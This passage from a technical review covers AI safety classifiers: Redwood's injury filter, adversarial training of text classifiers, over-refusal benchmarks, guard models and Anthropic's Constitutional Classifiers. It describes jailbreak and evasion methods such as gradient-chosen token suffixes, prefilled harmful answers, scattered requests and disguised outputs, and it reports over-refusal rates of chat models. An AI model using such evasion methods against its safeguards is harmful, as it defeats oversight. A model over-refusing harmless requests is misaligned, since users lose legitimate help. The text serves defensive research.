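E = 1 + (1 − q) × E, which gives E = 1/q

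If three quarters of drafts pass, the system needs 1.33 drafts on average. If one in ten passes, it needs 10.

Pass rates differ greatly between prompts, and the difficult prompts use up most of the drafts. At their chosen thresholds, Ziegler and colleagues' filters rejected about 25% of random sentences but 50–60% of the sentences proposed during resampling. In an invented example with a similar gap, 90% of drafts pass for 90 quiet scenes and 10% pass for 10 battle scenes. With one draft per scene, the filter rejects 9 quiet drafts and 9 battle drafts, or 18% of the total. With resampling, the quiet scenes need 100 drafts and the battle scenes need another 100, so the filter rejects half of the 200 drafts to get 100 sentences.

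Each extra draft also gives the filter another chance to miss an injury, as Ziegler explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. If i is the share of drafts that contain an injury, m the share of injuries the filter misses and f its false-positive rate, then

share of injuries in the output = i × m / [ i × m + (1 − i) × (1 − f) ]

For ordinary stories, about 2.4% of drafts contained an injury. The filter missed about 0.08% of those and rejected about 25% of harmless drafts, so roughly 0.003% of output sentences contain an injury. For a battle scene in which 95% of drafts injure someone, the same filter would let an injury into 2% of its outputs. With no false positives the figure would be 1.5%, because harmless drafts would make up more of the output. So rejecting harmless drafts makes the output slightly less safe unless the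 stricter threshold also catches more injuries, which it normally does.

### Measuring quality

Resampling makes the text worse only if the filter tends to reject the better drafts. Many of the mistakes that Ziegler and colleagues published come from tense scenes. One filter rejected the line "I will have him", spoken by a menacing voice in the wind. Another rejected a description of a red button on the back of a truck, in a scene about chemical alarms. A filter that removes menace could easily make stories dull. Ziegler told Filan that he expected this to happen if the system wrote a whole story one sentence at a time.

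To measure how filtering affected quality, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to pick the better of two continuations, with a tie counting as half a win. If filtering does no damage, filtered text should win 50% of its comparisons with unfiltered text. The team first collected ratings for pairs of unfiltered continuations, between 4 and 100 pairs per prompt. They could then simulate any filter at any threshold, without paying for new ratings, by checking how often the continuations it would have passed had won.

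Redwood then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%. The chosen thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 1-in-500 chance of containing an injury. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, the filtered text won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

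| Filter's training data | Threshold | Win rate against unfiltered text | False-positive rate | Injuries missed | Injuries in output (estimate) | Prompts with no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 0.17% | 49.3% | 25.5% | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0030% | 4 of 5,000 |
| + handwritten attacks | 0.21% | 49.6% | 27.0% | 3 of 2,447 | 0.0049% | 3 of 5,000 |
| + paraphrased attacks | 0.17% | 49.2% | 27.8% | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0034% | 9 of 5,000 |
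| + tool-assisted attacks | 0.18% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0022% | 13 of 5,000 |

The win rates are close to 50% partly because the team chose thresholds that would keep them there. At lower, stricter thresholds, the lower end of the estimated win rate fell under 48%. The experiment therefore shows how strict the filter could be while lowering the win rate by about half a point to a point.

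Averaging over all prompts also makes the loss look smaller. When the unfiltered sentence would have passed the filter, Ziegler and colleagues counted the comparison as a tie, which is reasonable because filtering has no systematic effect on quality in those cases. About three quarters of the comparisons with the final filter were such ties. The filtered sentence must therefore have won about 48% of the remaining comparisons, in which the filter had rejected the original, to give an overall win rate of 49.4%. Some of that small loss comes from the 13 prompts with no output, which counted as defeats.

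The injury filter's 25% false-positive rate would make a chatbot unusable if it refused every flagged request. Anthropic's newer classifiers, by comparison, flag 0.05% of traffic. But the story system can try again when a draft is rejected, so readers' preference for its output fell by only half a point. This supports Ziegler's argument to Filan that output quality is a better-motivated measure than the false-positive rate for a system that generates text. However, output quality doesn't account for the computation needed to generate extra drafts and run the classifier on every one.

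### Missed injuries and adversarial training

Without a filter, 2.4% of the continuations in a test set of 100,033 contained an injury. With the filter trained only on ordinary stories, the estimated rate was 0.003%, an 800-fold reduction. The estimate is rough because it depends on two missed injuries, and its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%. Even at the top of that range, the filter reduced the rate more than 300-fold.

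This improvement came before any adversarial training. A very low threshold was enough to remove nearly all injuries from ordinary stories, and several of the few that remained were debatable. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good last time". The labelers took this to imply an injury or illness, but the researchers noted that he might have been drunk. Part of the 25% false-positive rate comes from setting the threshold low enough to catch sentences this ambiguous. Ziegler later told Filan that the team should have defined the forbidden outcome narrowly and trained the filter on a broader definition, so that it would have a safety margin and borderline sentences would not count as failures in the final test.

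For adversarial training, the team added 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases generated with the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 rewrites that contractors made with a tool that suggested which words to swap. With each addition, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so all four filters trained on the same amount of data. Adversarial examples made up about 11% of the final training set.

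After adversarial training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure, with or without the tool, though the figures without it come from a smaller experiment that puts the increase between 1.5-fold and 3.5-fold. The final filter also caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, while attacks that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. But a determined person could still break the filter in less than an hour, so the gain against deliberate attack was far smaller than the 800-fold reduction in failures on ordinary stories.

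On ordinary stories, adversarial training had no clear effect. The false-positive rate rose from 25.5% to 27.8% and then fell to 24.5%. Each figure is precise to about 0.3 points, so it is well established that false positives did not increase much. The evidence on missed injuries is much weaker, because a difference between two misses and three could easily be chance. The team also compared the filters at higher thresholds, where there were more misses to count, and again found no noticeable difference.

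### The team's reassessment

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Redwood Research called the tone of its original announcement "too positive" and apologized for giving a misleading impression of how much the team had accomplished. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. They "fell well short" of that aim. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training hadn't reduced their rate, and blatant failures remained.

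One injury that the filter missed took a team member about 40 minutes to find. In the middle of a gentle scene about flowers, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a stream of words about patrol vehicles and watercraft. The filter gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. Contractors had rarely supplied anything like it for training, because they were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury vague. Redwood Research suggested rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures instead, and retraining the filter much more often so that contractors could not keep reusing the same trick.

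A follow-up test suggested that the filter had learned little from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although contractors had labeled most rewrites of this kind as injurious. At the strict threshold, it did catch attacks that earlier versions had missed, but Redwood Research suspected that much of this gain came from recognizing the contractors' style, which would not help against an attacker who wrote differently.

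The reassessment doesn't affect the finding about strict thresholds and quality, but it weakens the evidence that adversarial training leaves performance on ordinary stories intact. If the filter learned little from the attacks, that performance would probably have stayed the same anyway, so the result is weak evidence of what a filter would lose by learning to resist them properly. For the same reason, the experiment is poor evidence that the filter replaced fragile cues with better ones, as a classifier would have to do to escape the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described. The team also did not think they had shown that adversarial training fails, since they had used a small model and made several choices they would change. Larger models might learn more from the same examples, but it is unclear whether they would then reject more harmless sentences.

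### Questions with one right answer

Resampling works well for stories because many different continuations are acceptable. If the filter rejects a sword fight, the hero can talk his way out instead, and the story need not be worse. Filan contrasted this with Go, where winning requires choosing from a narrow range of moves. Ziegler agreed that the freedom of storytelling had made it easier to maintain quality, and guessed that on tasks with less freedom, a filter could not be as strict without a significant loss of quality.

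A patient might ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and a self-harm filter might tend to mistake the correct answer for dangerous advice. In this example, whose figures are again invented, the language model gives the right dose in 90% of drafts and a wrong one in 10%, and the filter passes all the wrong ones. If the filter rejects a quarter of the correct drafts at random, 67.5 correct drafts and 10 wrong ones survive out of every 100, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If it rejects 95% of the correct drafts, 4.5 survive alongside the 10 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 31%. If it rejects all the correct drafts, the system writes ten drafts on average and always gives the patient a wrong dose.

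The last case is the realistic danger, because correct drafts all contain the same fact. A filter that wrongly rejects one of them will probably reject the rest, so resampling does not help. An average false-positive rate of 25% could mean that the filter rejects a quarter of the drafts for every question, or that it rejects every correct draft for a quarter of the questions. Resampling works well only in the first situation. In the second, a developer would do better to refuse those questions, or fall back on a weaker model as Anthropic did with Fable 5, than to keep sampling until something passes.

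Even for stories, the quality standard was fairly easy to meet. Contractors judged a single sentence and were told to look for little more than coherent English that made sense in the story. A loss of quality too small to notice in one sentence might become obvious over a chapter. The unfiltered text may also have been easy to match. The language model had trained mostly on fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, because of a sorting mistake, and Ziegler acknowledged that a weaker model would have made the quality bar easier to meet. Ziegler and colleagues credited much of the filter's reliability to the strict thresholds that the task allowed, and said that other kinds of open-ended writing would need their own tests.

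## Open text classifiers: model size, added reasoning and false alarms

Redwood Research's filter was one small model, so the experiment could not show whether a larger one would have learned more from the same attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) hardened text classifiers of many sizes in the same way, then attacked each one. They used open models, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can repeat the tests, whereas most figures for commercial safeguards come from the companies that sell them.

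### Attacking small and large classifiers

The classifiers were built from two families of language models. Pythia, which was designed for research, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5, a more capable family from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a label, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. Some classifiers learned to spot spam or negative film reviews. Others learned to pick the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations, which is close to what a reward model does. There were also two artificial tasks, one comparing passwords and the other comparing word lengths.

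Every attack added 10 to 25 meaningless tokens to a text and left the rest unchanged. The simplest attack tried tokens at random. The strongest ran a separate search for each text and chose tokens using the classifier's gradients, which requires access to its weights. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it turned a correct label into a wrong one, so texts the classifier already mislabeled did not count.

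Before any hardening, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference.

The team did adversarial training in rounds. In each round they attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They strengthened the attack as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took more compute, and they used more in total than small models to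 become equally robust. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but it did not grow.

Size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues had trained the classifiers to resist attack tokens at the end of the text. When they moved the tokens to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the beginning, no model of any size resisted reliably.

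Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose during adversarial training, as it had for Redwood Research's filter, whereas for image classifiers it usually falls. However, Howe and colleagues measured it on only 500 examples. For a spam classifier that is 99% accurate, that gives a margin of error of almost one percentage point, so they would not have noticed a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%.

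The attacks may also have been unusually easy to resist without adding false positives. Honest emails rarely end in a string of gibberish, so a classifier loses no useful information by learning to ignore such strings. Jailbreaks in fluent English resemble legitimate requests much more closely, so resisting them will probably cause more false positives.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

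Attack success rose smoothly with the compute an attacker spent. Howe and colleagues described the relationship with a straight line:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log(κ) + b

Here ρ is the attack's success rate, κ is the compute used for it, and a and b are constants fitted to each classifier. When success is rare, ρ is roughly proportional to κ^a. If the slope a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who used four times as much compute would succeed about twice as often. The slope was usually smaller for larger models, with exceptions on some tasks, so extra compute usually helped the attacker less.

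For each classifier, the team then estimated how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate on one text after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before to reach the same success rate. If both sides double their compute, the attacker's success rate will therefore rise.

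When the same amount of compute was used for defense, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if models keep growing, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. Later results in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) are less encouraging. Among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, larger ones took more compute to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak. The benefit of size also varied between types of attack.

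Hardening took little compute in absolute terms. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of Pythia's original training compute cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attacker used 0.0001% of that original compute on each email, so attacking ten emails took as much compute as the entire hardening. This favors the defender as long as attackers have to start again for every text. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage because the attacker has to search for it only once.

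### XSTest and OR-Bench

Tests on spam and film reviews are little help in measuring over-refusal, which depends on how a model responds to harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests, written by hand, with 25 of each of ten kinds. Llama 2, then Meta's latest chat model, refused to answer "Where can I buy a can of coke?" because it interpreted the question as a request for illegal drugs. The set also includes 200 unsafe prompts, most of them small edits of the safe ones, to detect models that answer everything.

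With Meta's standard instructions attached to every conversation, Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partially refused another 22%. Without those instructions, it refused 14% outright. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, an explanation that is still useful even though these models are long out of date. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed a violent phrase in a safe setting such as a video game, often while acknowledging the setting.

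In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless requests that still sounded dangerous. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were really harmless, leaving 80,000 prompts. A harder set of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused.

A score on the hard set is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, because the set consists of prompts that similar models had already refused. Cui and colleagues built the collection partly because randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few refusals. If one request in a thousand on some service resembled the hard set, and a model refused 40% of those, the refusals would add only 0.04 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate.

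Some of the refusals may also be correct. In a check against expert labels, the three voting models passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of the surviving prompts would be harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that is about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard set contains. The true number is probably lower, but selecting prompts that several models refuse will tend to pick out the mislabeled ones.

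OR-Bench is more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Across 32 chat models, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89. The safer models mostly refused more of both, and few achieved a better trade-off. Adding instructions to be both safe and helpful also increased both kinds of refusal, but the balance varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% and 10% more.

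### Comparing guard models

Researchers usually rank guard models by F1, an average of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items,

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + false-positive rate)

The best open guards now have F1 scores of around 85%. A guard could reach that score with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, or with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 34%, but these two guards would not suit the same product. *DecipherGuard* (2025) criticizes F1 for failing to penalize excessive false alarms. It also reports that guards block significantly fewer harmful prompts when they are rewritten as jailbreaks.

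False-positive rates, where researchers report them, vary with the guard and with the harmless material. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran guards over the answers of Gemma 2, an open chat model from Google. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of answers to XSTest's safe prompts but 13.2% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 8.6% on XSTest and 3.1% on MMLU. A developer who relied on XSTest would choose Llama Guard and get about four times as many false alarms on exam questions. Sets of alarming but safe prompts usually overstate everyday false positives, but they do not put an upper limit on them. Llama Guard may have flagged more MMLU answers because the questions cover subjects such as medicine and law. The team also checked each answer repeatedly as it grew and counted any flag, which gave the guards several chances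 to make a mistake.

Granite Guardian also caught more harm in this test. When an attacker had already supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Granite Guardian stopped 96–99.6% of the continuations, compared with 91–95% for Llama Guard. The ranking can differ for other attacks. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content, and that requests written in cipher were particularly hard to detect.

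Developers of new guards often report much better figures. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.42%, a recall of 98.4% and an average delay of 22 milliseconds. The false-positive rate comes from one mistake in 238 harmless items, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.3%. The test items also came from the domain the developers had built the guard for.

False alarms can do more harm when the guarded model has to carry out a task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on language models that control robots. One guard, EMBGuard, wrongly flagged 26.8% of safe instructions. The agent finished 45% of safe tasks with EMBGuard, compared with 62% without a guard. Giving EMBGuard the robot's camera image lowered the false-positive rate to 18.1% and raised completion to 51%, but it also weakened the signal the guard used to catch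 attacks. Some guards made the agent 15 or 20 times slower.

Delays are even harder to compare across papers than error rates. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measured a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds for its guard in one server setup and 32.75 milliseconds in another, with the same weights. In the same comparison, a guard with 1 billion parameters was nearly twice as fast as one with 0.6 billion. The paper's guard also caught all but 4 of 4,417 attacks in a Russian-language set, but the set contained only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate.

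### Guards that reason before answering

Some guards write an explanation before they give a label. GuardReasoner, the best-known example, produces about 270 tokens of reasoning for each decision. Because a language model generates tokens one after another, most of the time goes to writing the explanation, which people read only when a decision is disputed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed GuardReasoner's largest version at 792 milliseconds per decision in *REALGUARD*, compared with 64 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard, an open guard of the same size that gives only a label.

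Liu and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without having the model write it out. Starting from trained GuardReasoner models, they replaced the written explanations with latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. They removed the written reasoning in three stages, first about whether the request was harmful, then about whether the answer was a refusal, and finally about whether the answer was harmful. The guard repeats the loop until it estimates that it has finished. A separate small model can write an explanation afterwards on request, which adds about a quarter of a second.

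| Guard | Parameters | Method | Mean F1 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | Label only | 83.0 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | Label only | 84.5 | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Label only | 84.5 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion | Written reasoning | 81.7 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | Written reasoning | 82.5 | 622 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | Written reasoning | 84.0 | 792 ms |
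| REALGUARD | 1 billion | Latent reasoning | 82.9 | 27 ms |
| REALGUARD | 3 billion | Latent reasoning | 84.3 | 49 ms |
| REALGUARD | 8 billion | Latent reasoning | 84.9 | 57 ms |

Latent reasoning made the guard 13 to 16 times faster and slightly more accurate. It is less clear how much reasoning was left, since the 8-billion-parameter version went through the loop an average of 1.6 times. That version began as a trained GuardReasoner model, so some of its improvement may come from the additional training. Qwen3Guard, which does not reason, scored about as well. The table cannot isolate the value of reasoning because the guards also differ in training data, but it gives developers little reason to generate a written explanation for every request.

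Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, also removed the loop. They started with a guard that writes one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares the two. They trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to imitate the first guard's internal states using 32 extra tokens placed after the prompt, all processed in one pass. LR-Guard ran 19.4 times faster than the original on one prompt at a time and 10.9 times faster on 50 at a time. On the tests that matched its training data, its F1 stayed within about 1.5 points of the original's.

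Changing the training data made a much larger difference than adding written or latent reasoning did in any of these comparisons. LR-Guard scored 83.7 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, after training on ToxicChat, but only 69.3 after training on another safety dataset. Readers can't tell from either team's headline F1 scores how many harmless prompts would be blocked.

### Defenses trained into the chat model

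Developers can also harden the chat model itself. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations during training, which avoids the slow search for adversarial wording. Howe and colleagues thought this faster search might shift the balance of compute toward the defender, but they left both methods for future work.

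Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of another method, deep alignment, which trains a chat model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse in its first few words, so an attacker who can supply those words often gets the rest of the answer. The team's alternative, Any-Depth Alignment, leaves the chat model's weights unchanged. It inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at intervals during an answer. In one version, the model then continues for a few words, and the system stops the answer if they form a refusal. In the other, the system decides whether to stop by using a probe on the model's internal state at the marker. The results below are for Gemma 2, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already supplied.

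| Defense | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms, MMLU | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 47–61% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95–99% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, short continuation | 79–94% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues write that models given deep alignment often refuse harmless requests at double-digit rates. In the table, the hardened Gemma 2 refused 12.8%, but the untreated model refused 14.0%, so hardening added no refusals. On Llama 2, they report that deep alignment improved robustness but increased over-refusal. Whether hardening increases over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the model, and measuring its effect requires the refusal rate before hardening.

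The probe's 0.4% needs a similar correction. The false alarms in the first two rows are the chat model's own refusals, while those in the other three are only the flags raised by the added check. Gemma 2 still refuses 14% of XSTest on its own when the probe is running, so a user would be refused between 14.0% and 14.4% of the time. The probe adds almost nothing to over-refusal, which is a good result, but it does not reduce it. On BBH, a set of harmless reasoning puzzles, the probe falsely flagged 1.8% of items.

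The near-perfect recall also might not hold against an attacker who knows about the probe and looks for wording that both persuades the chat model and keeps the probe's score low. The probe cut the average success rate of four automated jailbreak methods on Gemma 2 from more than 50% to 2%, but the main experiments don't include an attack designed to evade the probe. Howe and colleagues, by contrast, aimed every search at the hardened classifier. The benchmark scores for REALGUARD and LR-Guard come from fixed collections of prompts, so they don't show how well either guard would work against someone trying to defeat it.

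A developer who hardens the chat model might have to harden it again after each update. After 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the deep-aligned Gemma 2's refusal rate on 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still stopped more than 99% of these attacks after 1,000 steps.

Another recurring task is resetting thresholds for new kinds of input. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that three open chat models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages such as English and Chinese but 43.9% in languages with little online text, such as Swahili and Khmer. The models' activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in those languages, but the scores based on them were lower overall. AdaSteer, a defense that pushes activations toward refusal, refused so many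 harmless prompts that its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were only 6.8 percentage points apart. The researchers widened the gap to 54.5 points by adjusting a small classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, without using a larger model.

### Size without hardening

Chat models show no consistent link between size and over-refusal. On OR-Bench's hard set, the largest Llama 2 model refused 96% of the harmless prompts and the smallest refused 87%. In the Llama 3.1 family, the smallest model refused the most, at 31%, compared with 3% for the middle one and 6% for the largest. In the Qwen 1.5 family, the middle-sized model refused the most. Training evidently affected refusal rates more than size did.

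Enlarging a guard model brings small gains that soon level off. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised Qwen3Guard's F1 on user requests by 3 points and nearly doubled its delay, and the 4-billion version already had almost all of that gain. Changing how the model's middle label, for controversial content, was counted had a larger effect. Treating that content as safe instead of unsafe raised the largest version's score on requests by 7 points, though it lowered the score on answers by 2. On a set of jailbreak prompts, REALGUARD's 3-billion-parameter version scored 97.5 and its 8-billion version 95.7.

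Scaling up a text classifier without hardening it makes it slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs and increases the compute each attack needs. Larger models respond better to adversarial training, since they need fewer examples and handle modest changes in the attack better, but they cost more to run on every request.

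## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: false refusals and compute, 2025 to 2026

A larger classifier uses more compute on every request, and at a company with millions of users even a small rise in refusals affects many people. Anthropic has published figures for both across several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the classifiers' reported compute fell from 23.7% of the guarded model's compute to about 1%, and reported refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction in compute is well supported. But most of the fall in refusals came before any of the techniques in the 2026 paper, and the two refusal figures measure different things.

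### Training on written rules

Sharma and colleagues started from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules describing harmful and harmless content. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful rules cover acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless rules list more than a hundred topics. Many involve chemistry, such as fireworks, soap and wastewater. Others are unrelated to it, and some of those, such as phishing scams, are plainly malicious. The classifier should let phishing through because it is meant only to stop chemical weapons.

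A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests on these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests supplied by contractors. Each example starts from a rule that determines its label, so nobody has to judge it by hand, as contractors did for Redwood Research's injury filter. These automatic labels can be wrong, and the team left automatically generated attacks out of one later version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the forbidden topics.

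The team trained the input and output classifiers on this data. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Since the system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, what matters is the highest estimate so far. Sharma and colleagues built this into training by using

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

as the prediction at token t. Here s_t is the classifier's raw estimate, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. By the end, it learns only from the highest-scoring one. This arrangement lets users see an answer as Claude writes it, but it is slightly less accurate than a classifier that gives its verdict as a word. It can also react too late. In about 1.2% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system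 stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

Some refusals are deliberate. The input classifier blocks any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private code, even for messages about gardening, because the output classifier could miss a coded answer.

### How permitted topics limit false positives

If a developer trains a classifier only on chemical weapons and everyday requests, any mention of a chemical reaction separates the two groups well. The classifier can then learn to treat chemistry itself as a sign of harm, and it will refuse students' chemistry questions. Adding harmless chemistry to the training data makes that shortcut useless. Adding phishing scams makes malicious intent in general useless as a shortcut too.

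Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the examples generated from the harmless rules while keeping the contractors' harmless requests. Classifiers trained with those examples were more than 40% more robust than those trained without them. The researchers set thresholds by limiting false positives, so the benefit appeared as robustness. A developer could use the same benefit to reduce refusals instead. Removing only the harmless chemistry topics, only the other harmless topics, or only the malicious topics also made the classifiers worse, so no single group explains the improvement.

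When a classifier refused too many requests on some harmless topic, the team added the topic to the constitution and retrained the classifier. This reduced false positives in preliminary experiments. They also found it better to start from a language model that had no safety training yet. A finished chat model may already treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, and the classifier training then has to undo this.

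### From 44% of traffic to 0.38 points

Sharma and colleagues' prototype covered all four kinds of weapon and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had designed it for robustness, with little regard for refusals. In a bounty program, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical, so the test showed only that a classifier can withstand skilled attackers when its refusal rate isn't limited.

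The team then lengthened the list of permitted topics, added training data and more ways of rewriting it, and reset the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used before. The improved version for the same four fields refused about 1.74% of traffic. On a sample of the bounty attacks, it let through less than the 0.5% the prototype had allowed. That test favors the new version, because participants had written their attacks against the prototype. Still, resetting the thresholds alone could not have cut refusals 25-fold with no measured loss of robustness.

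The best-known figures come from another version, which covers only chemical weapons. It raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and its computing cost by 23.7%. With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for Claude without them. Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, with and without worked examples or written reasoning. All three variants caused more refusals and cost more to run than the trained Haiku classifiers.

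Attackers eventually broke the chemical-weapons system. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people with some success at jailbreaking spent about 3,700 hours on it during a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had survived a similar number of hours, so reducing false refusals may also have reduced robustness. But the demonstration's participants had an easier task, because they needed answers to fewer questions and an automated grader immediately showed them whether an attempt had worked.

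The effect on chemists was also much larger than the average of 0.38 points. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level set.

Sharma and colleagues expect this problem to shrink, because larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. However, they compared the classifiers with robustness fixed at 20%. A filter that catches 95% of attacks needs a much lower threshold, which may flag more of the difficult questions, so the trend might be weaker at that level.

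### What the 23.7% pays for

Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from Anthropic's public prices and 1,000 real exchanges. Leaving out a negligible charge for the verdict itself, the calculation is

overhead = c × (N + M) / (a × N + b × M)

where N is the length of the prompt, M is the length of the answer, and c is what the classifiers cost per token they read. The guarded model costs a per token to read the prompt and b per token to write the answer. On average, N was about 19,300 tokens and M about 600.

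About 97% of the tokens that the classifiers read therefore belong to the prompt. The 23.7% overhead comes mostly from having a second, smaller model read everything the first one has already read. A service with short prompts and long answers would have a lower overhead, since writing a token takes more compute than reading one. The most promising way to cut the overhead is to avoid the second reading, as Anthropic did a year later.

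### Reading the prompt and answer together

Before reducing compute and false refusals, Cunningham and colleagues had to fix two weaknesses. Attackers got harmful requests past the input classifier by scattering them through long, innocent-looking prompts. They also got harmful answers past the output classifier by having them disguised, as in the "food flavorings" example.

The team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in small batches as Claude writes it, reading each batch together with the prompt. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognizable once Claude starts reassembling it. The existing input classifier did this job well without new training. Compute rose 50% because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers as well as the prompts, whereas a smaller model had checked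 the answers before.

By using more compute, Cunningham and colleagues cut the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that attackers found per thousand attempts by more than half. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Refusals also fell, from 0.073% of production traffic to 0.038%.

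### The two-stage cascade

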